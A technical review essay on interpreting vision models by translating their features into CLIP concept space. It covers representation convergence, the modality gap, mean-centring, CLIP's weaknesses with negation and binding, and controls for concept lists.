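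*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the results of Smith and colleagues to invariances, which are changes in the input that leave a model's features the same. The water-only model is invariant to adding a boat to a lake, and ordinary stitching ignores this. The paper proposes training the joining layer to reproduce the second network's internal activations up to its penultimate layer, and testing how the joined networks handle invariances.

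### The case for trusting the map

The water-only model is an extreme case, and there are good reasons to expect real aligners to do better. An affine map can't detect anything by itself, so if the "boat" score separates lakes with boats from otherwise similar lakes without them, the features must contain information about boats. Memorisation can't explain the good fit, because R² measures fit on new pictures. A classifier that encoded only water would also do badly on ImageNet classes such as "canoe", "speedboat" and "lakeside".

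Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if they learn from different data or from text instead of pictures. If this Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, we should expect a good linear fit between ResNet-50 and CLIP because both models represent the same world. Concepts that CLIP has but the other model completely lacks should also become rarer as models improve.

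*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) adds theoretical support by proving that the similarity between two models' representations bounds the error after stitching them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

### Tests of the convergence hypothesis

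Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each captioned picture, researchers use a vision model to find the ten nearest pictures and a language model to find the ten nearest captions, then count how many belong to the same pairs. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 0.3. Among 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the pictures in one model with those in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher CKA scores by chance. Wider models have more dimensions in which random similarities can arise, and deeper models have more layers from which researchers pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs many times and recorded the score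 τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

For example, an original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

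Later papers disagree about both halves of this conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test on much larger collections, one with 15 million items. With more candidates, the vision and language models often each found a better match, but no longer the same one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relational structure does converge, both in local neighbourhoods and in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links connecting all the items.

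Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these papers disagree partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection, so it is harder for two models to match on all ten. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, overlap stays fairly stable. About 88% of the tree links that models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test. Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. For one family of language models, this calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

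These results don't establish whether an aligner is reliable, because a linear fit requires a different kind of similarity. Multiplying one feature by 100 could change the nearest neighbours of almost every picture, yet an exact least-squares fit would be just as good. The distances between pictures may therefore differ between two models that are still easy to align. Conversely, two models could give most pictures the same neighbours even if one didn't represent boats, since a lake with a boat resembles other lakes in many ways.

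The hypothesis also describes a general trend, while people often use concept translation to look for exceptions, such as a classifier that has learned a shortcut. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, without a criterion for what gives a representation its content, apparent convergence may be only spurious correlation. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task. In the boat example, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether z represents water or boats. One has to check how z responds to images that contain only one of them.

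### Controls that could separate the two views

One control is to train a vision model without a particular concept, fit an aligner and check whether the concept still appears in the translation. This control is imperfect because the features may contain information about a concept even if it was left out of the training data. Smith and colleagues passed greyscale digits through an untrained ResNet-18, and a linear classifier correctly identified 97.9% of the digits from the features before the first block and 82.9% from those before the last layer. A model trained without boats might therefore still encode enough about their shapes for an aligner to detect them.

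A safer test would remove the information from the input. One could convert every picture to greyscale before it enters the vision encoder, but fit the aligner to CLIP's embeddings of the colour originals. The encoder then can't distinguish a red car from a blue one of the same brightness. If its translated features still had an AUROC of 0.70 for "blue", compared with 0.75 for an ordinary encoder, correlations with sky and sea could explain most of the ordinary encoder's performance on that test. If the greyscale encoder scored 0.52, the aligner would deserve much more trust. The colour-patch experiments of Smith and colleagues follow the same principle, but they tested stitching with labels rather than a map to CLIP.

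An untrained encoder is another useful baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from one to measure how much the joining layer learns by itself. Bansal and colleagues had done this in 2021 and found that accuracy fell at later layers, which they took as confirmation that the joining layer was not doing the learning. Smith and colleagues found that untrained networks failed in some settings, but in the colour-patch test one worked as well as a trained network, with 100% accuracy at every layer.

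*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) made a similar comparison between language models and found that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612. Part of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared architecture rather than what they have learned. This doesn't necessarily apply to ResNet-50 and CLIP's vision transformer, which have different architectures. Fitting an aligner to an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of the usual R² depends on training.

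One can test whether an existing model responds to a particular concept by editing pictures. If the encoder responds to boats, adding a boat to an empty lake should raise the "boat" score. For the water-only model, the score would stay at 0.9, because the feature doesn't change and the aligner has no other input. An increase could also come from traces of the editing, so one should compare it with the effect of adding another object of the same size, such as a rock.

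Nicolson and colleagues' chest X-ray study is also relevant because it used a planted shortcut, so they knew what the network had learned. But they tested whether a map could find a cue that the network used. The boat problem instead requires testing whether a map reports a concept that the features can't contain.

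## Errors inherited from CLIP and from the list of concepts

Even a perfect aligner would give wrong descriptions wherever CLIP matches images and phrases badly, and it could only choose phrases from the concept list. R² doesn't measure either problem, because it compares mapped features with CLIP's image embeddings and involves no text.

### Why a similarity score has no natural zero

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, passed 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found that its image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart. They called this the modality gap. Each region is also narrow. Pairs of captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, and pairs of pictures 0.47, regardless of subject. A picture therefore can't be expected to have a similarity near 1 to a phrase that fits it and near 0 to one that doesn't.

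A similarity of 0.25 between a photograph and "in a tree" therefore means little by itself. In TEXTER's ImageNet tests, the phrases Text-To-Concept chose were barely more similar to the photographs than phrases drawn at random from the bank.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues point out that two encoders with random starting weights already place their outputs in separate regions. But when they removed the gap before training, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75, compared with a final gap of 1.30 from the usual start. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found that the contrastive loss creates a gap even when both encoders receive the same kind of data. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs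 of altered copies of the same handwritten digits. A gap still appeared at low temperatures, and CLIP also learns a low temperature of 0.01.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, blame an imbalance of information instead. A caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, and the image encoder gets no information about which ones. They tested this with synthetic pictures of digits, changing how many attributes the captions mentioned while keeping the pictures the same. The two accounts may be compatible, because Mager and colleagues applied rotation, cropping and noise to each copy separately, so each encoder received some information that the other lacked.

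Schrodi and colleagues' account matters most for concept translation. If it is right, CLIP's image encoder learns to emphasise what captions usually mention, mostly objects. The aligner's target then contains relatively little about lighting or texture, so a ResNet-50 feature for either would barely raise R².

### Mean-centring

The usual correction, which Bhalla and colleagues use in SpLiCE, subtracts the average image embedding from each picture's embedding and the average concept embedding from each phrase's embedding, then rescales the results to length one. This can change which phrase ranks first.

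Suppose a picture has the embedding (3, 4) and the average picture has (3, 1). The concept list contains "scenery" at (4, 3), "in a tree" at (0, 5), "furniture" at (4, −3) and "indoors" at (0, −5), so the average phrase is (2, 0). Centring subtracts the average picture from the picture and the average phrase from each phrase, so the picture becomes (0, 3), "scenery" becomes (2, 3) and "in a tree" becomes (−2, 5).

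| Phrase | Raw similarity | After centring | After centring, with "indoors" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scenery" | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| "In a tree" | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

"Scenery" came first in the raw scores partly because it has a large first coordinate, as does the average picture. Centring removes that advantage. In the last column, "household goods" replaces "indoors" on the list. It is a near-synonym of "furniture" and also lies at (4, −3). This change moves the average phrase to (3, 0.5) and puts "scenery" first again, although the picture and both phrases in the table are unchanged. A centred score always depends on the other phrases on the list and on the pictures used for the average.

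This affects what negative scores mean. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* also centres its embeddings, and it reported "−flight" as a sufficient set for many of ResNet-18's cars. The minus sign means only that the mapped features were less like "flight" than the reference average, not that ResNet-18 detected the absence of flight.

Without centring, every phrase carries a fixed advantage or handicap. If m is the average picture and u is a particular one, then

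u · t = (u − m) · t + m · t

and the last term is the same for every picture. If m · t is larger for "wheels" than for "ears", a requirement such as "wheels above ears" may hold for pictures that show neither.

### Closing the gap

It might seem better to move the two regions together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show why this can backfire. Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. Moving pictures by −αg and phrases by +αg changes their dot product to

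u · t + α u · g − α g · t − α²‖g‖²

For a given picture, only the term −α g · t differs between phrases. Phrases whose embeddings point away from g therefore score higher relative to the others, whatever the picture shows.

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, using class names as the phrases. A small shift often helped, but a large one concentrated predictions on a few classes. At the worst setting for each dataset, a total of 33,804 predictions changed from right to wrong, and the five most common wrong classes in each dataset received an average of 67.2% of them. Some datasets have only ten classes, so five would receive a large share anyway. Subtracting the predicted bias reduced the concentration on every dataset and usually recovered some of the lost accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the 67.2% figure.

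In concept translation, the same bias would rank a few phrases first for many unrelated pictures. One can check for it by counting how often each phrase ranks first across a varied collection of pictures. Mean-centring removes nearly all the effect of the shift, but Sato and colleagues found that it also changes the original accuracy by an amount that depends on the dataset. A phrase's high ranking is weak evidence about the vision model if it appears only with centring or only without it.

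A constant shift can't make the image and text embeddings have the same internal arrangement. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the encoder that Moayeri and colleagues used as a target, the two rankings disagreed on 49.65% of pairs for CIFAR-100. Unrelated rankings would disagree on half. The measure gives distant classes as much weight as close ones, so the nearest few neighbours may still match. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that even a gap of zero doesn't mean that matching pictures and texts are aligned.

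Schrodi and colleagues also found that two embedding dimensions can perfectly separate pictures from texts. These dimensions vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. If a dimension varies among pictures but not among phrases, predicting it adds the same amount to every phrase's score, so it would raise the aligner's R² without improving the description. Deleting the separating dimensions closed the gap between pictures and texts but made CLIP less accurate.

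More elaborate corrections may do better. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, report benefits from spectral and optimal-transport methods, but *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier corrections that sometimes made performance worse. Mager and colleagues instead change the training loss so that it also contrasts pictures with other pictures and texts with other texts. When they fine-tuned on captioned photographs, this loss reduced the gap and gave better zero-shot accuracy than the ordinary loss on all four benchmarks. Anyone using the resulting model as a target would have to fit a new aligner.

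Another option is a CLIP whose dimensions are easier to name. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which most sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP's shared space responded only to pictures or only to text. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues trained a CLIP with 55,296 non-negative dimensions, fewer than 1% of them active at a time. It reached 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary model. Mapping ResNet-50's features into this space would be awkward, though, because an affine map would need about 113 million weights.

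### Phrases that CLIP misreads

Some phrases have misleading embeddings no matter how one centres them, and negated phrases are the best-known case. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested models on retrieval and on multiple-choice questions whose captions state what a picture lacks. The models often did no better than guessing. If "without snow" lies close to "snow" in CLIP space, a classifier that relies on snow could wrongly receive the description "without snow". It is safer to leave negated phrases off the list and look for low scores on the positive phrase, as Moayeri and colleagues did in their image search.

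CLIP also has trouble telling which property belongs to which object. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) asked models to choose between a correct caption and one with two properties swapped, such as "the paved road and the white house" and "the white road and the paved house". CLIP chose correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did about as badly when the swap reversed a relation, as in "the grass is eating the horse". A translation could therefore include "blue truck" for features that represent a grey truck under a blue sky. CLIP made the same error when it assigned the birds' main colour to their other body parts.

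CLIP is biased towards objects, but Schrodi and colleagues found that a stronger bias was not in itself associated with worse recognition of attributes. They trace the bias to captions, which mention a given object more reliably than a given attribute.

CLIP is also weak at counting, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced it. "Two wheels" and "four wheels" are both close to "wheels", so a high score for "two wheels" is poor evidence that a classifier tells bicycles from cars by the number of wheels.

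Written words in pictures also mislead CLIP's image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The risk is greatest for methods that pass example pictures through CLIP, such as CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens. They may name a neuron "sale" when it responds to white paper labels, if the labels in its top pictures happen to have that word on them. An aligner is less exposed because it uses CLIP's image encoder only during fitting. After that, if the vision model is a ResNet-50 that can't recognize written words, its features give the aligner no information about the word, although the aligner may have learned to associate price tags with shops.

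The tests that exposed the problem with negation date from 2025, so it clearly persisted after the original CLIP. Newer models can also do poorly on scenes with several objects. The sparse CLIP of Qin and colleagues, trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, was slightly better on average than its ordinary counterpart at classification but worse at finding the right photograph for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). They suspect that it concentrates on the main subject, while captions often describe several. For a particular project, CLIP's performance on the listed phrases matters more than its results on general benchmarks. One can test "blue truck" by giving CLIP photographs of blue trucks and of grey trucks under blue skies. If CLIP's own image embeddings can't separate the two groups, the translated score should not be read as evidence of the truck's colour.

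### The nearest phrase may not fit

A method that returns the top three phrases will do so even if none fits. Suppose the list of concepts contains only "violin", "teapot" and "glacier", and their similarities to a photograph of a cat are 0.21, 0.19 and 0.18. With CLIP's maximum scale of 100, softmax turns these similarities into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so "violin" looks like a confident match even though it is a bad one.

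Canizales and colleagues found several odd explanations for CLIP's own zero-shot predictions. Besides "fairy", the most common sufficient and contrastive sets for annual crops included "coal". A set for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for lakes mistaken for forest combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". The classifier was CLIP itself, so a bad map from another vision model can't have caused these results. The list had only 150 words, chosen from a general vocabulary, and may have lacked better ones for satellite pictures. That explanation fits "sausage" less well, since the list did contain "boat" and "sea".

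A longer list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE, with the 10,000 most frequent words from a large set of web captions, to the text embeddings of class prompts before and after prompt learning. Prompt learning replaces the wording around the class name with trained vectors. For the class "annual crop land", it pushed "farmland" and "crops" out of the top ten words and brought in "defend" and "baseman". Across 11 datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the original ten words stayed in the top ten.

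Kamiya and colleagues suggest that the list's poor coverage of satellite terms contributed to the result for crops. They also warn that related words can replace one another in the decomposition, so some of the change may come from the method rather than the prompts. One could measure this effect by removing a random tenth of the dictionary and decomposing the same prompt again. If half of the prompt's remaining top ten concepts changed, a similar change after prompt learning would be weak evidence that the prompt's meaning had changed.

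Overlapping phrases can also hide a classifier's dependence on a concept. Suppose "sea" and "ocean" have the same embedding and a picture needs a total weight of 0.6 in that direction. SpLiCE can give all of it to "sea", all of it to "ocean" or 0.3 to each, with the same error and the same penalty. Erasing "sea" then removes 0.6, nothing or 0.3. A classifier that depends on the sea might keep its prediction because the weight on "ocean" remains. Grouping near-synonyms and erasing them together would avoid this.

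Researchers also choose how many phrases to show. Kamiya and colleagues needed about 450 words to reconstruct a learned prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they displayed ten. They describe the ten as illustrative and did not measure how well those words alone represent the prompt.

The wording of the prompt template also affects how phrases rank. If a phrase ranks third with "a photo of" and fortieth with "a picture containing", averaging the templates hides this difference, but reporting the range of ranks would show it.

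### How high a score should be

With a threshold, a method can return no label, as SemanticLens does for low-scoring neurons. But a single threshold for all phrases is hard to justify when m · t differs between them. One can instead set a threshold for each phrase using pictures known not to show the concept. For "snow", the threshold could be the score that only 1% of snowless pictures exceed.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high for a long list. With 130 phrases that don't apply to a picture, an average of 1.3 would exceed their thresholds by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 73%. With 20,000 such words, about 200 would pass. A longer list therefore needs stricter thresholds, which make it easier to miss concepts that are present.

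### Lists written for the predicted class

TEXTER and FaithTrace get most of their phrases from a language model that receives only the name of the predicted class. For "cat", the model will suggest whiskers, pointed ears and soft fur. If a classifier recognised cats entirely by the cushions they sit on, these phrases would still fill most of the list, and "cushions" could appear only if a second model, which receives the photograph, proposed it. A reader who sees "whiskers" may conclude that the classifier uses sensible evidence, but almost any phrase from the list would have given that impression.

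Plausibility ratings can't detect this bias. If 95 of 100 phrases are typical of cats, picking one at random gives a plausible explanation 95% of the time. Using a language model to rate plausibility worsens the problem, since it probably has the same associations as the model that wrote the list. Canizales and colleagues also used a language model to judge relevance, but they started from a vocabulary that was not written for any class, so implausible explanations could at least appear.

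Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, show how a mixed list can expose a problem that a list for one class would hide. Their method, EZPC, uses concepts that GPT-3 wrote from class names, but it pools the concepts for many classes. It learns a matrix A with one column per concept. Each column starts as the concept's text embedding, and training minimises

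L = L_match + λ L_recon

The first term keeps the columns close to the original phrases, and the second preserves CLIP's predictions. A column can still move away from its original phrase, such as "feathers", but keep that phrase as its label. On ImageNet-100, raising λ from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on the training classes from 69.9% to 70.6%, but unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations.

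Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the concept scores add up exactly to the class score. The scores add up at either setting, so this doesn't guarantee that the concept names are right. The drift would have been much harder to notice if the list had contained only phrases about the predicted class, because whichever phrase came first would have sounded reasonable.

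### Controls for the list

A simple control is to shuffle the classes, for example by explaining "cat" predictions with the list written for "fire engine". If the best phrases from the wrong list score almost as high as those from the cat list, a high score is not evidence of a good explanation. Another control is to pool the lists for all classes and count how often the top-scoring phrase comes from the predicted class's own list. With ten lists of equal size, chance would give 10%. A result of 90% would show that the phrases depend on the class, but not that they name the cue behind the prediction, because features near "cat" in CLIP space also tend to be near "whiskers".

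Canizales and colleagues ran a related check by pooling pictures from different groups, such as correctly classified cars and misclassified trucks. Each explanation then covered a much smaller share of the pictures, which they take as evidence that the explanations are specific to a group. The check rules out words that apply to every group, but "plate" would still pass as an explanation for annual crops if it applied only to crops.

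Irrelevant phrases provide a baseline for the score. The random-word bottlenecks described earlier provided one for accuracy, and showed that accuracy can stay high when the words mean nothing. For a single picture, one can add 100 unrelated phrases and return an explanation only if it scores higher than all of them. The tests of TEXTER and FaithTrace also included random phrases, but drew them from the same list as the explanations, so they control for the choice of phrase within the list but not for the list itself.

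The most useful concept lists include wrong reasons for a prediction as well as right ones. The chest X-ray study by Nicolson and colleagues could reveal that a network relied on support devices because its 5,000 candidate sentences came from radiology reports. A language model asked for visible signs of a collapsed lung might never have listed a pacemaker, and the biased network's features would then have been matched to plausible symptoms instead.
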